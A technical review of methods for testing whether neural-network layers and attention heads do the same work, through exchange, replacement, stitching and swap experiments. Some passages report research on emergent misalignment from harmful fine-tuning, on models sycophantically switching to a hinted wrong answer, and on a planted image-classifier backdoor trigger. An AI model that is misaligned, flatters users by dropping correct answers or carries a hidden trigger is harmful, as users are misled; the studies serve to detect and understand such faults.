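Suppose one layer adds 1 and the next adds 5, so that an input of 0 comes out as 6. Researchers commonly change such a pair in four ways:

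| Test | What the researcher does | Output for input 0 | What an unchanged output would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position exchange | Makes the two layers trade places | 6 | The order of the layers doesn't matter |
| Layer replacement | Copies one layer's weights over the other's | 2 or 10 | One layer can do the other's work in that slot |
| Deletion | Skips one layer | 5 or 1 | The network doesn't need that layer |
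| Weight averaging | Puts one layer with averaged weights in place of both | 3 | The two sets of weights are compatible |

The exchange succeeds perfectly even though the layers do different things, because both still run and addition gives the same total in either order. A successful exchange therefore shows that order doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that the layers have the same function. Mario Capecchi's exchange of Hoxa3 and Hoxd3 was more informative because mice express the two genes differently, so each protein had to work where the other normally would. By contrast, two layers of a transformer write into the same residual stream, and neither has to perform the other's function after an exchange.

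The same point holds for layers whose contributions depend on their input. Let $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$ be what two neighbouring layers add to the stream $x$. Exchanging them changes the result by

$$\big[g_1(x+g_2(x)) - g_1(x)\big] - \big[g_2(x+g_1(x)) - g_2(x)\big],$$

while replacing the second layer with a copy of the first changes it by

$$g_1(x+g_1(x)) - g_2(x+g_1(x)).$$

The first expression depends only on how much each layer's contribution changes when the other layer runs first. It is zero if both contributions are constants, such as 1 and 5. The second expression compares the two contributions directly.

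If two layers compute exactly the same function, both the exchange and the replacement tests succeed. When the match is only approximate, an exchange can do more harm than a replacement because it alters two slots instead of one. For example, suppose the first layer doubles its input and the second adds 1, so an input of 0.75 gives 2.5. Exchanging the layers gives 3.5. Replacing the second layer with a copy of the first gives 3, and replacing the first with a copy of the second gives 2.75, so both replacements stay closer to the original output.

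### Exchanging heads within a layer

Exchanging two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, only changes the order in which the layer adds up their outputs. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives a short proof. The network's output stays the same whatever the heads do, even if the weights are random, so a researcher learns nothing about the heads' functions from this exchange.

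Two heads must be exchanged whole to preserve the layer's function. For two heads with four internal coordinates each, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 rearrangements that always preserve that function. Moving a single coordinate from one head to the other is not among them, and it changed the output in a test. Some models save memory by having several heads share weights. In those models, *LEMON* (2026) notes, a researcher can reorder heads only within a sharing group.

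*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that if every head in a layer has a different rule for where to attend, no combination of the other heads can reproduce one head's output on all inputs, unless that output is always zero. The theorem only rules out a match across all possible inputs, so two heads could still be nearly equivalent on ordinary text.

Weight averaging is also hard to interpret because heads can be reordered. A layer and a copy with its heads in a different order compute the same function, but averaging their weights position by position mixes unrelated heads. When Garcia replaced layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium with the average of their weights, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 1.85, 51 times the 0.036 from copying one layer over the other. Two layers with the same function could fail in the same way, so a failed average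 doesn't show that the layers differ in function.

### A decade of shuffled layers

Layer tests began with image classifiers. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) describes deleting single layers from a residual network and from VGG, which has no residual stream. Deleting any one layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance, but deleting most layers individually barely affected the residual network. The paper attributes this to the residual network having many short paths that don't depend strongly on one another.

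*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) offers a different explanation, in which successive layers refine the same estimate. It also notes that researchers had shuffled layers only within a stage, because layers in different stages have different shapes. A network could tolerate shuffling because its layers contribute independently or because they repeatedly refine the same estimate, so the tolerance alone doesn't show whether the layers do different jobs or the same one.

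Deletion gave similar results in transformers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped middle layers, reordered them and ran them in parallel. The models could still do some kinds of task under all three changes, and Sun, Pickett and colleagues concluded that the middle layers are surprisingly uniform. The reordering result is weak support for that conclusion, because a layer that adds 1 and a layer that adds 5 can also be reordered without changing the output, even though they do different things.

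Running two layers in parallel, with the same input to both and both contributions added to the stream, tests whether the second layer needs the first one's output. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports that running layers in parallel worked well for consecutive pairs and less well for triplets. Shuffling the early layers or the last two did serious damage, and shuffling neighbours did less harm than shuffling layers further apart.

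These results may not carry over to newer designs. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, trained models with ten kinds of residual connection. In the standard design, the deep layers' representations became increasingly alike. Layers stayed more distinct in two newer designs, one with several parallel streams and one that lets each layer read all earlier layers directly. The large language models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 already use related designs.

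### Replacement and exchange on the same layers

Garcia compared replacement and exchange directly, calling the second "interchange". If $p$ is the original network's distribution over next words and $q$ the altered network's, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The two distances average this over a set of prompts $x$:

$$d_{\mathrm{repl}}(i,j) = \max\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow j}),\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{j\leftarrow i})\Big),$$

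$$d_{\mathrm{exch}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j}).$$

Here $i\leftarrow j$ means layer $j$'s weights overwrite layer $i$'s, and $i\leftrightarrow j$ means the two layers are swapped. Either layer can replace the other, and the formula uses the worse of the two results.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, numbered from 0, which make 276 pairs. The replacement distance was below 0.05 for 18 of them and below 0.10 for 98. Most of the closest pairs were among layers 4 to 8, while every pair that included the first or last layer had a distance above 2. The ranking depended partly on the text. Layers 4 and 5 were the closest pair on a varied set of prompts, but layers 1 and 2 were the closest neighbours on Wikipedia text.

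The "symmetrised mean" column in Garcia's results, described as the average of the two directions, can't be right as labelled. It gives 0.00101 for layers 4 and 5, but the larger of the two values is 0.036 and KL divergence is never negative, so their average must be at least 0.018. The published confidence intervals are for this column, so they don't show how precise the 0.036 is.

A low replacement distance also needs a comparison with deletion. Garcia supplies one using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. These are the increases in GPT-2 Medium's perplexity:

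| Slot | Layer skipped | Neighbour's weights copied in |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 5.6% | 5.5% (from layer 5) |
| Layer 5 | 5.1% | 6.6% (from layer 4) |

Replacing the layer with the copy worked no better than removing the layer in one case and worse in the other. The network still works with the copy because removing the layer does little harm, so the closest pair in the study provides no evidence that one layer can perform the other's function.

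### When the two tests disagree

Replacement and exchange gave similar distances in GPT-2, but they differed in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers. Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers at most three apart. Every replacement distance was at least 0.171, while 18 exchange distances were below 0.10. For layers 25 and 26, the replacement distance was 0.334 and the exchange distance was 0.056. These two layers behave somewhat like the layers that add 1 and 5, in that their order matters little but neither can replace the other.

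Garcia also followed the difference through the training of two Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from along the way. The average replacement distance minus exchange distance for neighbouring layers grew as follows:

| Model | Before training | After 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.035 | 0.263 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.034 | 0.403 |

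A few pairs account for much of the average. The larger model ended with the larger mean difference but the smaller median, 0.067 compared with 0.148.

The growing gap between the two distances suggests that layers become more specialised as they train, but the gap would also grow if both distances increased in proportion. In Garcia's own 24-layer models, the ratio of exchange distance to replacement distance rose between 5,000 and 30,000 steps, from 0.38 to 0.83 in one version and from 0.46 to 0.68 in another. The relative gap therefore narrowed, although this training was much shorter than Pythia's.

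The gap between replacement and exchange could also change as the layers' contributions grow or shrink. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, deleted single layers from six training runs of a small Pythia model. On average, a deletion changed the model's top prediction 29% of the time at step 14,000 and 37% of the time at step 143,000. Over the same period, the typical contribution of a layer grew from 0.39 to 0.59 of the size of the residual stream. When Tao and colleagues scaled the missing contributions to the same relative size at both stages, the later network reacted slightly less than the earlier one. Deletion had a larger effect later in training because the layers were writing more, and larger contributions might also widen the gap.

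Garcia states that exchange never did more damage than replacement, but results in an appendix show that exchange is the gentler test mainly for neighbouring layers. In a model with 152 million parameters, the median ratio of exchange distance to replacement distance was 0.35 for neighbours, 1.16 for layers three apart and 1.44 for layers four apart.

### Choosing layers to remove

Engineers want to know which layers they can remove to make a model smaller and faster. Garcia scored each layer by its smallest distance to any partner, removed the layers with the lowest scores and measured how much perplexity rose. The table also includes two scores based on activations. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, measures whether two layers arrange a set of inputs in similar patterns. Block Influence measures how much a layer changes the direction of the stream.

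| Basis for choosing layers | Qwen3-8B: 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers | Llama-3.1-8B: 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 45.4% | 9.2% | 40.3% | 85.0% |
| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 116.5% | 9.2% | 39.1% | 84.7% |
| CKA | 9.6% | 24.3% | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Block Influence | 2.5% | 20.3% | 259.8% | 24.1% | 489.5% | 764.7% |
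| Random control | 6.6% | 17.2% | not given | 20.2% | 40.4% | 142.1% |

On Qwen, choosing by exchange was several times safer than choosing by replacement, and replacement did worse than the random control. On Llama the two tied, even though exchange changed the predictions less than replacement in all 31 neighbouring pairs. For the Qwen figures for three and five layers, Garcia restricted the exchange method to layers 15 to 21. When the method spread its choices across the network, the increases were 15.3% and 55.1%, still well below those for replacement.

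The connection between exchange and safe removal is an observation about particular models, and it's not obvious why it should hold. Garcia argues that if the order of two parts doesn't matter, their contributions are nearly independent, so removing the weaker one loses little. But even if contributions of 1 and 5 are fully independent, removing either changes the total.

The results are mixed even for Qwen. Across neighbouring pairs, the harm from removal had a rank correlation of 0.784 with replacement distance and 0.624 with exchange distance. Replacement distance was the better guide overall, but the pairs it ranked as best to remove were bad choices. Garcia reports a correlation of −0.229 for GPT-2 Medium as evidence that removing closer pairs does less harm, but a negative correlation means that removing them does more.

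A small rise in perplexity can also accompany a large loss on a particular task. Removing layer 17 from Qwen raised perplexity by only 2.5% and did not change its score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. But its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 66.2% to 49.6%.

### Similar activations don't imply replaceability

Removing the layer chosen by CKA in Qwen raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by exchange. This suggests that similar activations can be a misleading sign that a layer is redundant. But the comparison tests removal, and removing the layer chosen by replacement raised perplexity even more than removing the one chosen by CKA, so it doesn't show how well CKA predicts whether one layer can replace another.

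Chen and colleagues addressed that question more directly for heads in an image model. For each head they deleted, they ranked five others in the same layer by similarity to it and by how much of the damage each could repair at its best strength. The average correlation between the similarity and repair rankings was 0.018 when similarity was measured by attention patterns, 0.009 when measured by output direction, and −0.005 when measured by weights. None of the three measures was useful in practice for finding a substitute.

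Adjusting the substitute's strength mattered more. When Chen and colleagues gave each deleted head one fixed substitute, it repaired an average of 0.15% of the damage at its original strength and 21.9% when they adjusted its strength for each image. When they also chose the best substitute for each image, the average rose to 37.0%. These figures are upper limits, because finding the best head and strength required knowing the intact network's answer. The repairs for individual heads also may not add up when several heads are deleted together, since two of them may depend on the same substitute.

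Similarity between layers can hide differences between the heads within a layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, similarity between layers changes smoothly with depth, but *HydraHead* (2026) reports that most layers contain at least one pair of heads with almost unrelated outputs. Some layers contain both heads needed for long texts and heads that researchers can replace with little loss of performance.

### Replacing and moving single heads

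Garcia also copied individual heads between layers of GPT-2 Medium. All 80 copies changed the predictions by less than 0.005. This may only mean that one head out of 384 rarely matters much, since Garcia did not delete the same heads for comparison. In three of the five layer pairs, head 14 was the easiest to copy, which Garcia suggests may reflect a generic function. But heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection.

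*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) includes the missing comparison. The researchers replaced heads with short programs written to imitate their attention patterns. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, these programs did less damage than deleting the heads, however many heads they replaced. Programs written for a different kind of head did more damage than deletion, raising perplexity more than tenfold when they replaced only 5–10% of the heads. A wrong part can do more harm than a missing one, as with the altered tubulin in nc33 flies. The matched programs' advantage over deletion is therefore evidence that they do some of the heads' work.

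A head may also fail in a new place because its input is in the wrong form. Druzhinin (2026), in *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility*, moved heads between nearby layers of SegFormer-B5, an image model trained to pick out people. Each layer rescales and condenses the image data before its heads process it, and performance fell sharply when a moved head used the new layer's version of these steps.

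Druzhinin could gather 120 heads from 40 layers into 20, moving each by at most four layers, when the heads kept their original preprocessing. After equal retraining, the overlap between predicted and true outlines was 0.9607 with the heads moved and 0.9604 with them in their original layers, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment shows that useful heads can work at a different depth. It doesn't show that one head can do another's job, because all 120 still ran.

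## Can parts be exchanged between different networks, and does success mean they work alike?

Separately trained networks usually encode information differently, so a part moved from one network to another receives input it can't use. Researchers therefore train a small adapter to translate between the two networks, a method called stitching. Similarly, changing a single amino acid let the human protein PSMB7 work in the yeast proteasome. But an adapter between networks can have thousands of adjustable weights, so it can solve part of the task itself.

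### How stitching works

To compare networks A and B on some task, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Keep A's layers up to layer $i$ and B's layers after layer $j$.
2. Join them with a map $T$, usually a linear map plus a constant. In image networks, $T$ is typically a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image.
3. Train only $T$, and leave the weights of A and B fixed.
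4. Measure the stitched network's loss on new data and compare it with the loss of the intact network B.

In symbols, the stitched network and its penalty are

$$h(x) = B_{>j}\big(T(A_{\le i}(x))\big), \qquad \text{penalty} = \mathrm{Loss}(h) - \mathrm{Loss}(B).$$

A penalty near zero means B's later layers can do the task with information from A. A large penalty is harder to interpret, because training may have failed to find a good map.

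Lenc and Vedaldi proposed stitching in 2015. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used it to compare networks of the same design, and argued that stitching would fail if two such networks had very different internal representations. Their successful stitches seemed to support the idea that all good networks end up with roughly the same representations. But in *Model Stitching* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues reported that they could join late layers of one network to much earlier layers of another and still get high accuracy, even though layers so far apart should be doing different work.

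### Networks that use different information can still be stitched

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks that they knew relied on different cues. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on, which meant a network could classify the images by shape or by colour. They trained one network to use only shape, by giving the digits random background colours, and two to use only colour, one on images labelled by colour and the other on patches of colour with no digit. They then joined the front of each of the three networks to the back of the shape network. At all five layers they tried, every stitched network classified the coloured digits more accurately than the intact shape network did.

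The colour networks might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested another stitch on the plain colour patches, which contain no digits. Its back half came from a network that recognised grey digits with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network sorted the patches by colour with 100% accuracy at every layer. Stitching also succeeded when they replaced the front network's activations with noisy copies of ten random vectors, one for each class.

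They repeated the test with larger networks trained on photographs from ImageNet, on recordings of birdsong and on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer gives away the class. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the stitched networks classified correctly:

| Source of activations | Back network | Stitched before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the final classifier | Back network's own score |
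|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network | Birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized network | ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

Except in the third row, the last column is only a rough standard, because it gives the back network's score on different data. Sorting artificial clusters, for example, is much easier than recognising photographs. Some stitches in the table fail, especially at early layers. The coloured digits give cleaner evidence because the researchers controlled which cue each network used.

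### How the map can do the work

Suppose A's front layers turn the images of ten classes into ten tight clusters with centres $m_1, \ldots, m_{10}$, and B's back layers answer "class $k$" whenever they receive the vector $t_k$. If no centre is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a matrix $W$ with

$$W m_k = t_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The map only needs to send each of A's clusters to a place where B gives the right answer. It doesn't matter whether A formed the clusters from shapes, colours or birdsong. Smith and colleagues also think clustering is the most likely explanation, and they found that stitching accuracy fell when they added enough noise to blur the clusters.

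The same algebra allows a map with $W m_k = t_{k+1}$, which gives every image the next class's label. Smith and colleagues tried this by stitching a network to itself with shifted labels, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The stitch worked well, particularly in the later layers. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart, yet the map let the representation of a 7 substitute for that of an 8. A successful stitch at a late layer is therefore good evidence that A has separated the classes, but weak evidence about how.

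One control is to stitch from a network with random weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes this as a measure of how much unwanted learning happens in the stitch. If a random front gives 60% accuracy and a trained front gives 90%, training A accounts for at most the extra 30 points. But this control wouldn't have revealed the problem with the colour network, because its training did produce useful clusters, though from the wrong cue. A researcher would also need a front that had learned the same labels from different information.

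### Training the map to imitate the host

Another approach is to ask more of the map than correct answers. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compared four training targets:

- the correct labels;
- B's own output probabilities;
- B's activations at the layer where the stitch enters;
- B's activations at that layer and every later one before the output.

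They introduced the last of these and named it functional latent alignment. If $b_l(x)$ is the activation of layer $l$ in the intact network B and $\hat b_l(x)$ is the activation of the same layer in the stitched network, training minimises the average over inputs of

$$\sum_{l} C_l\,\frac{\lVert \hat b_l(x) - b_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert b_l(x)\rVert},$$

where the weights $C_l$ add up to 1. The sum runs from the layer where the stitch enters to the last layer before the output. A map that gets the right answer through an unusual route in B will score badly.

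This did not solve the problem. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a front network on small photographs in which the colour of a few added pixels revealed the class, then stitched it into a network trained on the ordinary photographs. In the deep layers, all four targets, including functional latent alignment, produced high agreement with the host.

Athanasiadis and colleagues then changed the images used to train the map. Suppose A registers only colour and B only shape. A represents a red 3 and a red 8 identically, so any map must send B the same vector for both, but the intact B gives two different answers. This conflict never appears in ordinary training data if every 3 is red and no 8 is. To find such cases, they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until A's front layers represented the result almost exactly as they represented a real image. They trained the map to reproduce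 B's response to these artificial images, then tested it on ordinary ones.

With this change, agreement for the network that used the pixel shortcut quickly fell to chance as more of its layers replaced the host's. When the target was the correct label, agreement stayed high, which suggests that the artificial images still contained the class information and that agreement fell because B treated them differently. Agreement also fell somewhat for a network that differed from the host only in its random starting weights. Without an independent measure of similarity, we can't tell whether that fall reflects a real difference or comes from testing B on such strange images.

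### Exchanging only what affects behaviour

Stitching overwrites B's whole state at one layer. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only part of it, and trains the exchange in both directions. The method extends distributed alignment search, which rotates one network's activations to isolate a variable, by giving each network its own rotation. With $b$ as the base input to host B and $s$ as the source input to donor A, the new state is

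$$h_B^{*} = R_B^{-1}\Big((I-P)\,R_B\,h_B(b) + P\,R_A\,h_A(s)\Big).$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are rotations with a scale factor, and $P$ selects the coordinates to exchange. Training also includes swaps between two inputs within A and within B. The reported score is the lowest accuracy across all directions.

In Model Alignment Search, the swaps within each network help exclude information that the donor doesn't use. Suppose network A keeps a count in one coordinate and an unused copy in another. A stitch can read the unused copy and pass it to B. But swapping that copy between two inputs to A leaves A's answer unchanged when it should change, so training favours the coordinate that A uses. Grant acknowledges that this reduces the use of irrelevant activity but doesn't guarantee its removal.

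Grant compared the methods on small recurrent networks that receive up to 20 objects and then produce the same number of response symbols. An ordinary stitch worked almost perfectly even when the map was limited to two dimensions. Model Alignment Search needed about four, as did distributed alignment search within a single network. This is partly because a stitch only has to produce one workable state of B for each answer, whereas the more restricted exchange has to work alongside whatever else B's state contains.

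The method also distinguished networks that behave alike. Recurrent networks and small transformers both learned the counting task with over 99.99% accuracy, but exchanges between their hidden states scored poorly. Earlier research had found that such transformers recalculate the count at every step instead of carrying a running total, so overwriting the hidden state doesn't have the lasting effect on them that it has on a recurrent network. CKA, which compares patterns of activation, gave a higher similarity estimate, which Grant considers potentially misleading.

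### Moving head outputs between misaligned models

Two networks trained from the same parent can often exchange parts without an adapter. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

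The researchers ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each head's output pushed the original model's activations towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced the share of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers gave rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, so the chosen heads contributed to the misaligned answers.

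For the transfers between copies, they used only the three shared heads and a different measure. They gave each model a fixed pair of answers and calculated its margin, the average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The recovery ratio compares a donor's effect on this margin with the effect of the host's own heads:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{margin with donor's heads} - \text{margin with original model's heads}}{\text{margin with host's own heads} - \text{margin with original model's heads}}.$$

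A ratio of 1 means that the donor's outputs have the same effect as the host's own.

| Host | Average effect of its own three heads | Medical donor | Finance donor | Sports donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.057 | – | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Finance | 0.120 | 0.59 | – | 0.98 |
| Sports | 0.100 | 0.83 | 1.04 | – |

All six transfers moved the margin in the same direction as the host's own heads on every prompt with a large enough effect to measure. But the effects are small, and there were only nine prompts. A change of 0.057 makes each token of the misaligned answer about 6% more likely relative to the aligned one. Averaging ratios also gives too much weight to prompts where the host's own heads have little effect. On one prompt, the medical model's own heads changed the margin by about 0.02, and the sports donor's ratio was 2.73. Dividing the average changes instead gives roughly 0.96 for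 that transfer, compared with the reported 1.19. The ratios above 1 are therefore poor evidence that a donor's heads work better than the host's own.

These transfers moved the heads' outputs, not their weights. Each output depends on everything the donor computed earlier, so the heads may only have passed on a difference that arose in previous layers. Haseeb and Tahir also did not test whether the transfers change the answers a model writes itself.

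### Moving attention patterns between training stages

A head's attention pattern determines how much information the head takes from each earlier position in the text. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) exchanged these patterns between two training stages of the same model to learn why models give up correct answers after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." They measured how much the hint raises the probability of the wrong option. This effect usually grew during the final stage, reinforcement learning, which follows a stage of training on preferred answers.

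They gave both versions the same prompt, recorded the attention patterns and ran each version with the other's patterns in six middle layers. All other computation used the host's own weights. If $D$ is the hint's effect in the donor, $H$ its effect in the host and $H^{*}$ its effect in the host after the swap, the share of the difference transferred is

$$M = \frac{H^{*} - H}{D - H}.$$

The swap transferred 0.72 and 0.73 of the difference in the two directions for the model Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo-2-7B.

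The controls took two attempts. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the middle layers must transfer more than twice as much as any random set of layers outside the circuit they were studying. Tulu failed this test because random sets that included layer 17 transferred 0.63 to 0.74. Layer 17, which contains an important head for following hints, transferred 0.68 and 0.64 on its own. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, excluding layer 17 and the other suspected layers, and all transferred less than 0.3 in both directions. This rules out a general effect of disturbing six layers, but the six middle layers are not the only place where the difference can be transferred. Swapping them together with layer 17 transferred 0.88 and 0.89, much less than the sum of their separate effects, so the two swaps partly move the same difference.

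Gupta and colleagues also copied weights. In Tulu, they replaced the query and output weights of six heads involved in following hints with those from the model before any assistant training. Tulu's rate of switching to the hinted answer was 0.81 to 0.82 with the copied weights and 0.80 without them. The older weights evidently work in the newer model, which suggests that later training didn't create this ability in those weights. In the reverse direction, copying the first 12 layers from an assistant-trained model into its parent raised the parent's rate from 0.21 to 0.90, so copying weights can change this behaviour when the copy includes the right layers.

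### How much does shared ancestry explain?

Human cdc2 rescued yeast after roughly a billion years of separate evolution. By contrast, the medical model in Haseeb and Tahir's experiment was only 397 training updates from its parent, and Tulu's weights changed by about 0.07% during the final stage of training. Most parts of such closely related networks should be exchangeable simply because training has hardly changed them.

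Shared ancestry also explains why these swaps work without an adapter. Head numbers are arbitrary, but two networks trained from the same parent inherit its numbering and much of the way it encodes information. The three shared heads in the misaligned models are therefore evidence that different harmful training data changed the same inherited parts, but not that unrelated networks would develop matching heads.

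But ancestry alone can't explain the transferred differences. The original Qwen model is at least as closely related to each misaligned copy as the copies are to one another, yet its head outputs reduced the effect that the other copies' outputs restored. Something the three copies gained in training must be responsible. It could be specific to misalignment or a general effect of training on advice. A donor trained on harmless medical advice would help separate these explanations.

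Swapping parts between closely related networks resembles the reciprocal hemizygosity test, in which geneticists compare two alleles in otherwise identical hybrids. These swaps are good at locating a difference because the rest of the two networks is so similar. To test whether separately trained networks have learned the same solution, researchers need parts from more distantly related networks. Those parts usually require an adapter, which may itself perform some of the function being tested.

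### Comparing networks without exchanging parts

Sun and Toneva avoid the adapter problem by comparing networks without running one on the other's activations. They call two explanations of how networks do a task equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test for this, Congruity, doesn't require a description of either explanation:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm.
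2. Check whether a network's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. Closeness means how well a linear map can predict one set of activations from the other, in both directions.
3. Repeat this $n$ times from each network's side, count the number of times $s$ that the answer is yes, and calculate $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the two networks are as alike as variants of one network, about half of the $2n$ checks succeed by chance, so $s/n$ and the score are both near 1. If every network is closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

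Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them, each with 100 implementations. Scores were high between implementations of the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 across the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method also detected partial similarity.

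They then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is Mary. Average scores within the Pythia and GPT-2 families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families. Ancestry may again be a confounder, though a weaker one, because models in a family share a design and training text, which might make their activations similar. The test also depends on knowing which components are irrelevant to the task. If a supposedly harmless change alters the algorithm, the variants are no longer the right comparison.

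Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare networks using only their weights. Their method, tensor similarity, applies to networks built from multiplication and addition, whose outputs are polynomials of their inputs. A typical layer computes

$$D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big),$$

where $D$, $L$ and $R$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Exchanging $L$ and $R$ changes the weights but not the function, so a direct comparison of weights could wrongly report a difference. Tensor similarity removes such differences. For functions $f$ and $g$, it equals

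$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}},$$

where the average is over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The researchers can calculate this exactly from the weights, without sampling any inputs. The result is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other on every possible input.

A test on the inputs 0 and 2 can't tell $2x$ from $x^2$, but their tensor similarity is 0 because the average of $2x \cdot x^2 = 2x^3$ over a symmetric distribution is zero. However, $2x$ and $4x$ have a similarity of 1, even though replacing $2x$ with $4x$ doubles the output. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that the host network will work after the swap unless the researcher also matches the scale.

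To test the method on a hidden change, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, then taught it to answer 9 whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trick worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. They measured how clearly each method separated versions of the network from before and after this training, as the average similarity within the two groups minus the average between them:

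| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity doesn't require this, and it also showed which output had changed.

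Most current language models contain operations that aren't polynomials, so researchers can't apply the method to them directly. The choice of inputs is also a judgement about what matters, since two networks that agree on every real photograph can get a low score for responding differently to random noise. A score of 1 establishes only that two networks have the same input-output map, up to scale, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present tensor similarity as a test of internal logic. The measure can't distinguish the two ways of computing XOR that Méloux and colleagues examined, because it is designed to ignore how a network arranges its calculation.

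## Can a swap mislead by pushing the network outside its normal range?

Swapping part of an activation can combine two normal activations into a mixture that no input produces. The later layers then process a state that never occurred in training, and the swap may produce the predicted answer through parts of the network that do nothing on ordinary inputs.

### Combinations that never occur naturally

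Only some swaps produce activations outside the natural range. Suppose a site has two coordinates and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The opposite combination gives (0, 0), which is inside.

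Suppose a later unit fires only when the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5. The largest sum on the disc is 1.41, at (0.71, 0.71), so the unit never fires on natural inputs. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so the unit fires. If this happens to push the output towards the predicted answer, the swap looks like a success.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues proved that the disc is typical. Swapping coordinates is guaranteed to stay inside the natural set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. A convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, has this property only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Rotating the axes first, as distributed alignment search does, can align them with a tilted box but can't turn a disc into a box.

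Grant and colleagues then checked three common methods in large language models:

- adding the average difference between two groups of activations;
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few features;
- swapping coordinates with a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many to swap.

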